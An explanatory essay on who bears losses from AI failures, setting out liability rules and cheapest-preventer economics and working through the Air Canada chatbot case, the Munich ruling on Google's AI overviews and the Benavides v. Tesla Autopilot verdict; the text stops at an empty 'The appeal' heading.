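# Who should bear the losses when AI fails: developers, deployers or users

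## The parties, the liability rules and the idea of the cheapest preventer

Liability law for artificial intelligence (AI) determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Most of it is tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them, whether or not they had a contract. Contracts, insurance policies and public funds may then shift the loss to somebody else. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot own property or be sued, so a person, a company, an insurer or the state ultimately bears every loss. Who bears it matters to the victim and affects who has a reason to prevent the next accident.

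When an AI system causes harm, several parties are usually involved. For example, a garden centre has a chatbot on its website. The software company that trained the underlying language model is the developer (EU law uses the word "provider"). The garden centre is the deployer, because it offers the chatbot as part of its business. A customer who asks the chatbot how to clear weeds from a path is the user. The chatbot outputs a weedkiller dose ten times too strong, the customer sprays it, and the runoff kills the fish in a neighbour's pond. The neighbour, who did not build, offer or use the chatbot, is a third party. To reduce the risk of the accident, the developer could have tested the model on questions about chemicals, the garden centre could have reviewed the answers about products it sells, and the customer could have read the label.

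One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer, and a garden centre whose staff type the questions is both deployer and user. Two large companies can also split the roles, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when Microsoft ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this spread of responsibility as one reason it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Another is that victims can seldom trace a harm to a particular design choice, because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

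### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence, a party is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. An American claimant must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury and was closely enough connected to it, and that there was damage. Deciding what counts as reasonable care often means weighing costs, and the best-known formula for doing so comes from the American judge Learned Hand. *A Public Choice Analysis* (Harris, 1992) gives the legal scholar Richard Posner's version, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if the probability of the accident times the size of the loss exceeds the burden of the precaution.

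Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts mostly reserve this rule for especially dangerous activities, such as work with explosives.

Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for defective products, falls between negligence and strict liability, because its strictness depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked bottle or a corrupted copy of a model. A design defect is present in every copy. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction, such as when customers aren't told that a chatbot is unreliable on chemical doses. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that American law became milder on design defects in 1998, when the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose "Restatements" guide judges,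 adopted a test that weighs a product's risks against its utility. This test is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

This matters for AI because a bad answer usually comes from the way the developer trained the model, and rarely from one corrupted copy, so the milder test will probably apply. Some scholars want to return to an earlier test, which looked at what consumers expect of a product. An article summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the Institute in effect discarded that test by treating malfunctions as departures from what the manufacturer intended. The earlier test would make the neighbour's claim much easier, because no gardener expects a tenfold dose.

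### How courts divide a loss

When several parties are at fault, American states divide the loss under different rules, and the choice of rule can decide whether the victim recovers anything. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an indivisible injury worth $100,000, for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Comparative negligence reduces the award by the victim's share, to $99,000, while contributory negligence bars the claim entirely. Many states compromise by barring only victims whose fault reaches 50% or 51%.

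Proportionate liability makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a rich defendant owes $1,000 and a poor one owes $98,000, the victim may never collect the larger sum. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect all $99,000 from the rich defendant, which can then try to recover $98,000 from the poor one. The choice between these rules decides whether the victim or the rich defendant bears the risk that the poor one can't pay.

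Colorado's SB 26-189 applies relative fault when an automated decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, so courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the developer owes nothing if the deployer used the system for something other than its intended purpose, and that the statute creates no new joint and several liability. The statute was signed on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

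Juries assign percentages of fault, and jurors may want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in written cases about generative AI, including one about a leaked manuscript and one about deleted business files. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks, 69 put some of the fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, part of the system's share went to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it going to the deployer.

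That count includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share to fill the gap, so it overstates how far people favour deployers. After allowing for scaling, 26 of 95 verdicts still moved extra blame to the victim or the user. Though a minority, these verdicts can cost victims a lot of money. Fault assigned to the victim reduces the award, and under proportionate liability the victim may recover nothing for fault assigned to a user with no savings. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability among careless deployers and users of generative AI. They concede that it would not help where the blame shifts only to the victim.

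### The cheapest preventer

These rules determine how a loss moves, but not who ought to bear it. The most influential answer to that question in the economics of law comes from Guido Calabresi. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, aim to minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. If nobody is certain whether an activity is worth its risks, they would put the cost on the party best placed to judge. For accidents, this suggests the party that can avoid them most cheaply, which economists call the least-cost avoider or, more plainly, the "cheapest preventer". If nobody knows who that is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whichever party can most easily find the cheapest preventer and pay or persuade it to act.

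Hand's formula uses similar arithmetic, but a court applies it after the accident to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a strict liability test that draws on the idea of the cheapest preventer. Their test is attractive for AI because a judge will struggle to say what another month of testing would have found, while the developer has at least some idea.

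The cheapest preventer may have done nothing wrong, since a company can behave well and still be the one that could have avoided the harm for the least money. A rule that gives every company the right incentives can also leave an injured person without compensation. Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one ground for placing a cost, alongside the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons".

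### A worked example

An AI system has a 4% chance each year of causing a third party a loss of $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. Each party can take one precaution, and the effects of the precautions add up.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Fall in the chance of loss | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the developer | $10,000 | 2 points | $20,000 | $10,000 |
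| Review by the deployer | $5,000 | 1 point | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Checking by the user | $30,000 | 0.5 points | $5,000 | −$25,000 |

Testing and review are worth their price. Together they cost $15,000 and cut the chance of loss to 1%, so precautions and expected losses total $25,000 a year, compared with $40,000 if nobody does anything. Adding the user's checking is not worthwhile, because it would raise the total to $50,000, more than with no precautions.

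If only the developer is strictly liable, it tests, because $10,000 of testing saves it $20,000. The deployer has nothing at stake and skips its review, and the yearly total is $30,000. If only the deployer is liable, it reviews, the developer does not test, and the total is $35,000. If only the user is liable, the user faces the full $40,000, a ruinous amount, and still does not check, because $30,000 of checking would save only $5,000.

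Making only the cheapest preventer pay therefore still leaves a worthwhile precaution undone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to the loss tends to invest too little in preventing it. Giving every party a share of the loss is not enough, though. In the example, testing costs $10,000 and saves $20,000, so the developer gains from testing only if it bears more than half of any loss. The deployer likewise gains from reviewing only if it bears more than half, and no fixed split can give both of them more than half.

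Negligence does better here, provided that courts can tell which precautions were worth taking. Each company then escapes liability by taking its own precautions, so both take care. If the deployer reviews but the developer skips testing, a 3% chance of loss remains and the developer faces $30,000 in expected damages, three times the price of the tests. If the developer tests but the deployer skips its review, the deployer saves $5,000 but faces $20,000 in expected damages.

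The last 1% then falls on the victim, which is a weakness of negligence. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1980) uses a model that separates how carefully people act from how much of an activity they engage in. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so they drive too much. Strict liability makes them count those accidents too. The same applies to the AI system in the example. If it earns the two companies $20,000 a year before precautions, they will spend $15,000 on testing and review and keep it running at a profit of $5,000. They do not pay the victim's expected loss of $10,000 a year, which means the system costs society more than it brings in. Under strict liability they would have to pay for that loss, so they would switch the system off.

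Unlike strangers, customers who know the risk treat it as part of the price. But Shavell points out that if restaurants were never liable for food poisoning, and diners knew the average risk but could not tell one kitchen from another, no restaurant would gain by being cleaner. People choosing between chatbots are often in much the same position. No liability rule is perfect when victims can also affect the risk, because injurers and victims would each have to bear all the losses to choose the right amount of their activity.

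Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, apply this reasoning to the AI chain. They would make developers strictly liable, because only a developer can accurately judge a design's benefits and risks, and because developers usually have assets and can spread losses through their prices. Operators, a group that includes most deployers and users, would be liable only for fault unless the use is exceptionally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable only for risks that were predictable given the state of the art, since nobody can take precautions against a danger they cannot foresee.

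Another article summarised by The ALI Adviser objects that the usual case for strict liability leaves out the extra cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is sceptical of special rules for AI in general. Dickinson argues that legislators lack the knowledge to write them and that large technology companies will shape them to their own advantage, whereas ordinary tort law already covers new technologies. This argument is mainly about whether legislators or courts should decide who bears the loss. A judge who applies ordinary negligence law still has to work out which party could have prevented the harm, and at what cost.

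### When the liable party cannot pay

The arithmetic so far holds only if the liable party can pay. A party with too few assets to pay the damages it might owe is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party has less reason to take care and that its victims are less likely to be compensated. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

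If the developer in the example has only $200,000 in assets and is the only party strictly liable, testing still reduces expected harm by $20,000 a year but saves the developer only 2% of $200,000, or $4,000. Because the tests cost $10,000, the developer does not test. If the accident happens, the victim recovers $200,000 and bears the remaining $800,000 of the loss.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because proper care removes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Under strict liability, testing saves a developer with $300,000 in assets 2% of them, or $6,000, so it does not test. Under negligence, with no review by the deployer, testing saves it the full 4%, or $12,000, so it does. The developer with $200,000 does not test even under negligence, because it would save only $8,000.

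Insurance can spread losses over many policyholders, but a developer with only $200,000 has little reason to buy $1,000,000 of cover, because four-fifths of the premium would go towards losses that it would otherwise never pay. The law can make insurance compulsory, but the developer may then take less care because the insurer bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer can see whether the developer tests, it can charge a premium equal to the expected loss, which is $20,000 with testing and $40,000 without, so the developer tests. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium is the same either way. Testing then saves the developer nothing, and it has even less reason to be careful than when its own $200,000 was at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can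 observe care and weakens it when they cannot.

The 1986 article discusses several other remedies, all with drawbacks. Requiring a minimum level of assets excludes firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. Safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge. Criminal penalties deter people who have no assets to lose, but they are costly to impose. The law can also extend liability to a second party that has money and some control over the first, just as employers are liable for harm their employees cause. With AI, that second party could be a large deployer that buys its model from a small developer and can insist on seeing the test results.

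### When bargaining repairs a bad rule

Parties can bargain to shift a loss that the law has badly placed. Li and colleagues, citing the economist Ronald Coase, note that parties who have full information and can bargain without friction will arrive at the best division of risk themselves. Under the earlier rule that makes the user alone liable, the user faces $40,000 a year. The user could pay the developer $15,000 to test and the deployer $7,500 to review. The user would still bear $10,000 of expected loss, for a total of $32,500. The developer would be $5,000 better off and the deployer $2,500.

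For this to work, the user must know what precautions exist and what they achieve, and must be able to check that the companies took them. Negotiating must also cost less than the deal is worth. Calabresi and Melamed count both ignorance and free-riding among the obstacles. A customer who pays for better testing improves the model for every other customer too, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Businesses that buy AI services in bulk come closer to meeting these conditions, and their contracts do reallocate losses. When the cheapest preventer is hard to identify, the deployer is often a sensible place to put the cost, since it deals with both the developer and the user.

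The neighbour with the pond cannot bargain at all. Before the accident, the neighbour has no contract with anyone in the chain and does not know that the chatbot exists or which customer will follow its advice. The neighbour also cannot avoid the risk by choosing another product. The companies may divide the loss among themselves afterwards, but the law determines whether they owe the neighbour anything.

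Any court ruling, statute, contract or insurance policy that places an AI loss therefore raises the same four questions:

1. Who pays first?
2. Who pays in the end?
3. Who could have prevented the harm, and at what cost?
4. What remains for victims or taxpayers to bear?

The liability rules divide a $1,000,000 loss differently when a developer with only $200,000 and a wealthy deployer are equally at fault, the developer for skipping its tests and the deployer for skipping its review. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $1,000,000 from the deployer. The deployer can then recover at most $200,000 from the developer, so it bears at least $800,000 and the victim bears nothing. Under proportionate liability, each owes $500,000. The deployer pays its share, but the developer pays only $200,000 before going bankrupt, which leaves $300,000 with the victim or any public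 services that step in. Under either rule, spending $15,000 on testing and review would have cut the chance of the accident from 4% to 1%.

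## False answers from company chatbots: when the deployer pays

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the deployer, Air Canada, responsible for the loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot answered a question about bereavement fares by saying that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to another page of the site that ruled out claims after travel.

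Moffatt bought a ticket, later bought another for the return flight, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed 880 Canadian dollars.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. He held that a chatbot is just a part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026) attributes the "separate legal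 entity" wording to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase.

The airline also pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. A third defence relied on the airline's contract with passengers, but it failed because Air Canada never produced the terms. Another company might therefore succeed with this defence if it had suitable terms and produced them.

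The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement on which the claimant reasonably relied. This is formally a fault rule, but Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without any evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot. If a company is liable whenever its chatbot contradicts its own web page, the rule is close to strict liability.

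Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. As Business Law Today notes, the ruling is not a court decision, so its influence depends on whether judges find its reasoning persuasive.

Air Canada paid Moffatt, but whether it ultimately bore the loss depends on who supplied the chatbot and on what terms, and the decision specifies neither. The airline could very probably have prevented the error at the lowest cost, because it wrote the fare policy and a single correction would protect every later customer. Moffatt recovered most of the claim, but only after 15 months.

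### Google's AI overviews

Google both built and deployed the tool behind the AI overviews at issue in LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Regional Court of Munich I. Google's AI generates these summaries in response to searches and displays them with links to web pages. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publishing house's online shop. That search produced an overview that began with "Yes". Two overviews that month linked the shop to subscription traps, unexpected bills after phone calls and frequent changes of name.

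The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source listed with the text was a law firm's warning about a different business, and none of the linked pages connected that business to the publisher.

The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a formal demand on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The accusations later disappeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies.

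Google's main defence was that a search engine only displays what other people have written. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that search engine operators need not check pages before listing them and must act only when somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that a general duty to check would threaten a service people need to find anything on the internet.

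The Munich court refused to extend this leniency to AI overviews. An overview has its own wording and structure, and none of the pages cited in this one connected the publisher to the dubious companies, so the court treated the text as Google's own statement. It found that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, and that people don't need overviews to search the web. It also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher would have no remedy against anyone for a falsehood that takes some research to detect. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the accusations.

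Google argued at the hearing that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court was willing to assume this, but held that someone who makes a false statement remains liable even if further research would expose it. German courts take the same view of newspaper headlines, because some people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

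The judgment is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat eight accusations about the publisher, most of which also apply to the subsidiary. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. The order resembles strict liability because German law does not require fault for it, but it covers only future conduct. The court left open whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, because Google had already received one by email and another through its form. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty to investigate complaints, including those about violations that are not obvious, may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is.

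Nobody received damages. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal fees. The publishers bear the rest, along with any sales they lost while the accusations were online, unless they win a separate claim. Google has no outside developer from which to recover its share.

The Munich ruling may not last, as So (2026) reported on 15 June in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. The ruling is dated 28 May 2026, although DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) placed it on 12 June. Google told The Decoder that it designs overviews to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's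 theory of liability unusual.

A court in Berlin reached a different view within days. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company brought trademark and competition claims over AI-generated search content about imitation fragrances. According to Grünecker, the court rejected the claims because users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, with the search company providing only the technical framework. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin court had to decide whether the text was the search company's own commercial communication, while the Munich court dealt with a damaging falsehood that no website had published.

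Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that broad liability would encourage companies to suppress too much. Schneier disagrees, arguing that a company is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries, and that if using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's overviews contained mistakes and estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes every search produces an overview, but even a small fraction of it would be too many for people to check.

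### Should the developer or the operator pay?

Schneier argues that the deployer should bear the loss, but he doesn't consider how this affects the developer's incentives when the two are separate companies. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) examine this effect with an economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. The model's "operator" is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who buys an AI system and acts on its recommendations. This person is usually both deployer and user.

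The expert chooses between a safe option, such as a proven building design, and a risky one, such as an innovative design. The safe option earns nothing extra and harms nobody. The risky option earns the expert V. With probability q, however, conditions are bad, and the risky option then costs a third party H, which is larger than V, and costs the expert d in lost reputation. Events unfold in this order:

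1. The developer starts from a baseline accuracy p₀ that everybody knows. It secretly decides how much to spend on raising this to p, and sets a price.
2. The expert sees the price but not p, and decides whether to buy.
3. The system recommends an option. With probability p it is reliable and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
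4. The expert can pay k to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.
5. The expert chooses an option. If harm follows, the liable party pays H.

Under operator liability, the expert pays. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the expert followed the system's recommendation to take the risk. The expert still pays if they took the risk against the system's advice or without using the system.

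Operator liability gives the expert exactly the right incentive to check, because the expert bears both the whole loss and the cost of checking. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see.

Developer liability reverses the problem. If the expert follows favourable recommendations without checking, the chance of harm is q(1 − p)/2, since harm requires bad conditions, a hallucination and an unlucky toss. Raising p by one percentage point saves the developer 1% of qH/2 in expected damages, so the developer keeps investing until further improvement costs more than it saves. But the expert becomes careless and, if the expected loss of reputation, qd, is smaller than V, never checks and takes every risk the system recommends.

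Operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to monitor the system. If the expert would not check under either rule, developer liability is at least as good. Operator liability would still stop the expert from relying on a very poor system, but a liable developer would not find it profitable to sell such a system anyway, and developer liability also makes the system more accurate.

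The best rule can change as the technology improves. Hallucinations become rarer as baseline accuracy rises, so each check prevents less harm, and eventually the expert rightly stops checking. Operator liability then has no remaining benefit, while developer liability still gives the developer a reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues show that developer liability is always better above some level of baseline accuracy. It is also better for options safe enough to be worth taking without the AI's advice, because the expert then behaves the same under both rules and only a liable developer invests in improving the AI.

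Some of their other results are less intuitive. If experts get better at spotting hallucinations, the developer may invest too little in accuracy because it expects them to catch the mistakes. Experts who care a great deal about their reputation may avoid an AI system when the developer is liable, since they know they will be tempted not to check its output.

### A worked example

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the comparison with invented numbers. Suppose the expert is an architect. An innovative design earns $4,000 more than a proven one (V), but has a 30% chance (q) of causing $20,000 of harm to a third party (H) and $4,000 of damage to the architect's reputation (d). Without advice, choosing the innovative design has an expected loss of $3,200. A check costs $200 (k) and exposes 80% of hallucinations (m).

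The table shows the results of the model's formulas for these values. The total gain is the developer's and architect's combined profit per project, after damages and the costs of checking and investment.

| Baseline accuracy | Total gain, operator liable | Chance of harm, operator liable | Total gain, developer liable | Chance of harm, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,120 | 1.5% | $987 | 5.5% |
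| 80% | $2,044 | 0.6% | $2,189 | 1.6% |
| 90% | $2,360 | 1.5% | $2,601 | 0.3% |

At a baseline accuracy of 50%, a liable architect checks every recommendation to use the innovative design, because a check costs $200 and is worth about $1,070. If the developer were liable instead, it would raise accuracy to 63%, but the architect would stop checking, and the loss of the checks would outweigh the gain in accuracy. If checking were impossible, holding the architect liable would produce $600, compared with $987 under developer liability.

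Developer liability becomes the better rule at a baseline of about 65%. At 80%, it produces the larger total gain even though harm is almost three times as likely as under operator liability. This is because checking costs money and discards some recommendations that were right by luck, so a liable architect uses the profitable design less often. De Chiara and colleagues can ignore the extra accidents when they rank the rules because they assume every victim receives full compensation. Where victims often recover nothing, the extra accidents are a reason to keep the operator liable at baselines somewhat above 65%.

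At 90%, a check is worth only about $190, so even a liable architect stops checking. Under operator liability, the chance of harm rises back to 1.5%, the same as with a much worse system. Developer liability now produces both the larger gain and fewer accidents. The exact turning points depend on the invented values. If checks were more expensive or less effective, the switch to developer liability would come earlier.

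Splitting the loss strengthens one party's incentive only by weakening the other's, as in the earlier example of testing and review. A more promising compromise is to hold the architect liable only for failing to check, and otherwise have the developer pay. De Chiara and colleagues find that this often performs better than operator liability if courts can verify the check. If nobody can prove what the check revealed, an architect with little reputation at stake may check just to escape liability and go ahead even after finding a hallucination.

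### How well the model fits the two rulings

In the model, the operator sees each recommendation before it can do harm. Air Canada's staff did not read the chatbot's answers before passengers did, and Google's staff do not read each overview. Companies like these can instead test the system in advance, add automatic checks and respond to complaints. The Munich court had such controls in mind when it found that Google could compare overviews with their sources, although it did not estimate the cost.

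In this broader sense of monitoring, the Air Canada ruling meets the model's condition for operator liability. The airline could compare the chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, and liability gives it a reason to do so, though a weak one. If a thorough test cost $10,000, it would take 13 awards the size of Moffatt's to exceed that, and few passengers will spend more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. Under the model's assumptions, the liable party pays for all the harm it causes, but small claims rarely achieve this.

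It is also unclear whether the chatbot hallucinated. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the wrong answer may have come from an outdated script. If so, the developer could have done little to prevent the error by improving accuracy, which strengthens the case for making the airline pay.

Both companies wanted users to do the checking. The model partly supports this defence in Moffatt's case, because Moffatt both acted on the answer and lost the money. De Chiara and colleagues show that a decision-maker who bears all the harm has the same incentives as a liable operator, so no liability rule is needed to encourage checking. Moffatt could have checked the answer with a click. But in the model, the decision-maker knows the system's baseline accuracy, and so knows whether a check is worthwhile. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one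 part of the website was accurate and another was not.

In the Munich case the defence is much weaker. A person who reads that a publisher runs scams can shop elsewhere, and the publisher bears the loss. The reader has almost no reason to check, even if checking is easy, and courts are unlikely to make readers pay for believing an overview. Only Google can improve the system, and it would have a financial reason to do so if the law made it liable. Because Google is both developer and operator, the dilemma in the model disappears. Liability encourages it to invest in both accuracy and monitoring, and it can choose the cheaper combination.

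The dilemma returns when a business buys its chatbot from a developer, but only if the buyer cannot observe the chatbot's accuracy. If it can, De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability is ideal, because a liable buyer will pay more for a more accurate system and the developer will invest to earn the higher price. A large airline can test competing chatbots on its own fare rules before signing a contract. A lawyer working alone can hardly do the same with a general-purpose model, so the case for making the developer pay is stronger in the lawyer's case.

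## Crashes with driver-assistance systems: how fault is divided between driver and manufacturer

A motorist using a driver-assistance system is in much the same position as the architect in De Chiara and colleagues' model, because a machine does most of the work and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. But the motorist has only seconds to do so, and a missed mistake can kill somebody outside the car. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury decided in August 2025 that the driver bore two-thirds of the fault for such a death and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay almost twice the victims' entire loss.

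### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic. Autopilot has a 45 mph limit on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

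According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. The two sides dispute whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. At 62 mph, the car was then about 150 feet from the Tahoe, roughly the distance it needed to stop even with instant braking. McGee had a much better chance to avoid the crash earlier, because he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, if he had been watching the road.

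The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had made Autopilot too easy to misuse. Tesla (2025), a post-trial motion, lists their three complaints about the design: that drivers could switch Autopilot on anywhere, that it checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and that its emergency brake did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. The lawyers also argued that the warnings were inadequate. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on county roads like this one.

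Some of the strongest evidence against Tesla concerned McGee's misuse of Autopilot in the three months before the crash, which Tesla recorded without significantly restricting his access. He had 23 "strikeouts" in that time, in which Autopilot shuts itself off because the driver is not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On the final trip, he had one strikeout and five audible warnings before the crash.

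After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. It contends that the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), rejected the recommendations. But NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. A Tesla survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

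It is harder to show that a better design would have prevented this crash. McGee said he knew it was his job to stop at signs, though he also believed the car would brake for a parked vehicle. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Alan Moore, another of their experts, conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But Cummings thought the changes in a later Tesla recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee, given his record, would probably have been suspended from Autopilot by that day.

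According to Fortune (2025), Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation in June 2025 but let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. The claims about design and warnings also went to trial. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, Bloom thought a jury could find Autopilot defective under either of Florida's tests, one based on what consumers expect and the other on whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits. The verdict suggests that the jury agreed with the complaints about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

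### What Tesla owes

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million goes to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee's share is $86.4 million. The plaintiffs had settled with him before the trial (WYSU, 2025), and because Florida uses proportionate liability, they cannot collect his share from Tesla. Few private motorists could pay close to $86.4 million, even with insurance, so the victims will probably go without most of that sum unless they keep the punitive damages.

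Punitive damages punish outrageous conduct, and a jury does not reduce them by the driver's share of the fault. This jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, or 188% of the victims' loss. The award greatly changes Tesla's incentives. A company that expects to pay a third of each loss will skip any precaution that costs more than a third of the harm it prevents, whereas one that expects to pay 188% may take precautions that cost more than they are worth. Economists defend such multiples when a company often escapes paying for similar harm, but Florida law bases punitive damages on how blameworthy the conduct was, not on how often that happens.

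The two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla says the limit should be based only on its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it should be based on the full $129 million, which would make the limit $387 million and leave the $200 million punitive award in place. As a fallback, Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its share of the compensation. It also argues that the jury overvalued the losses, giving Angulo $70 million when his side had asked for $54 million, and wants the $129 million cut to at most $69 million.

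| Result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | None | $42.6m |
| No punitive damages and losses reduced to $69m | $22.8m | None | $22.8m |

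Tesla's $172 million is slightly higher than the table's figure because it rounds its share up to $43 million.

### The appeal

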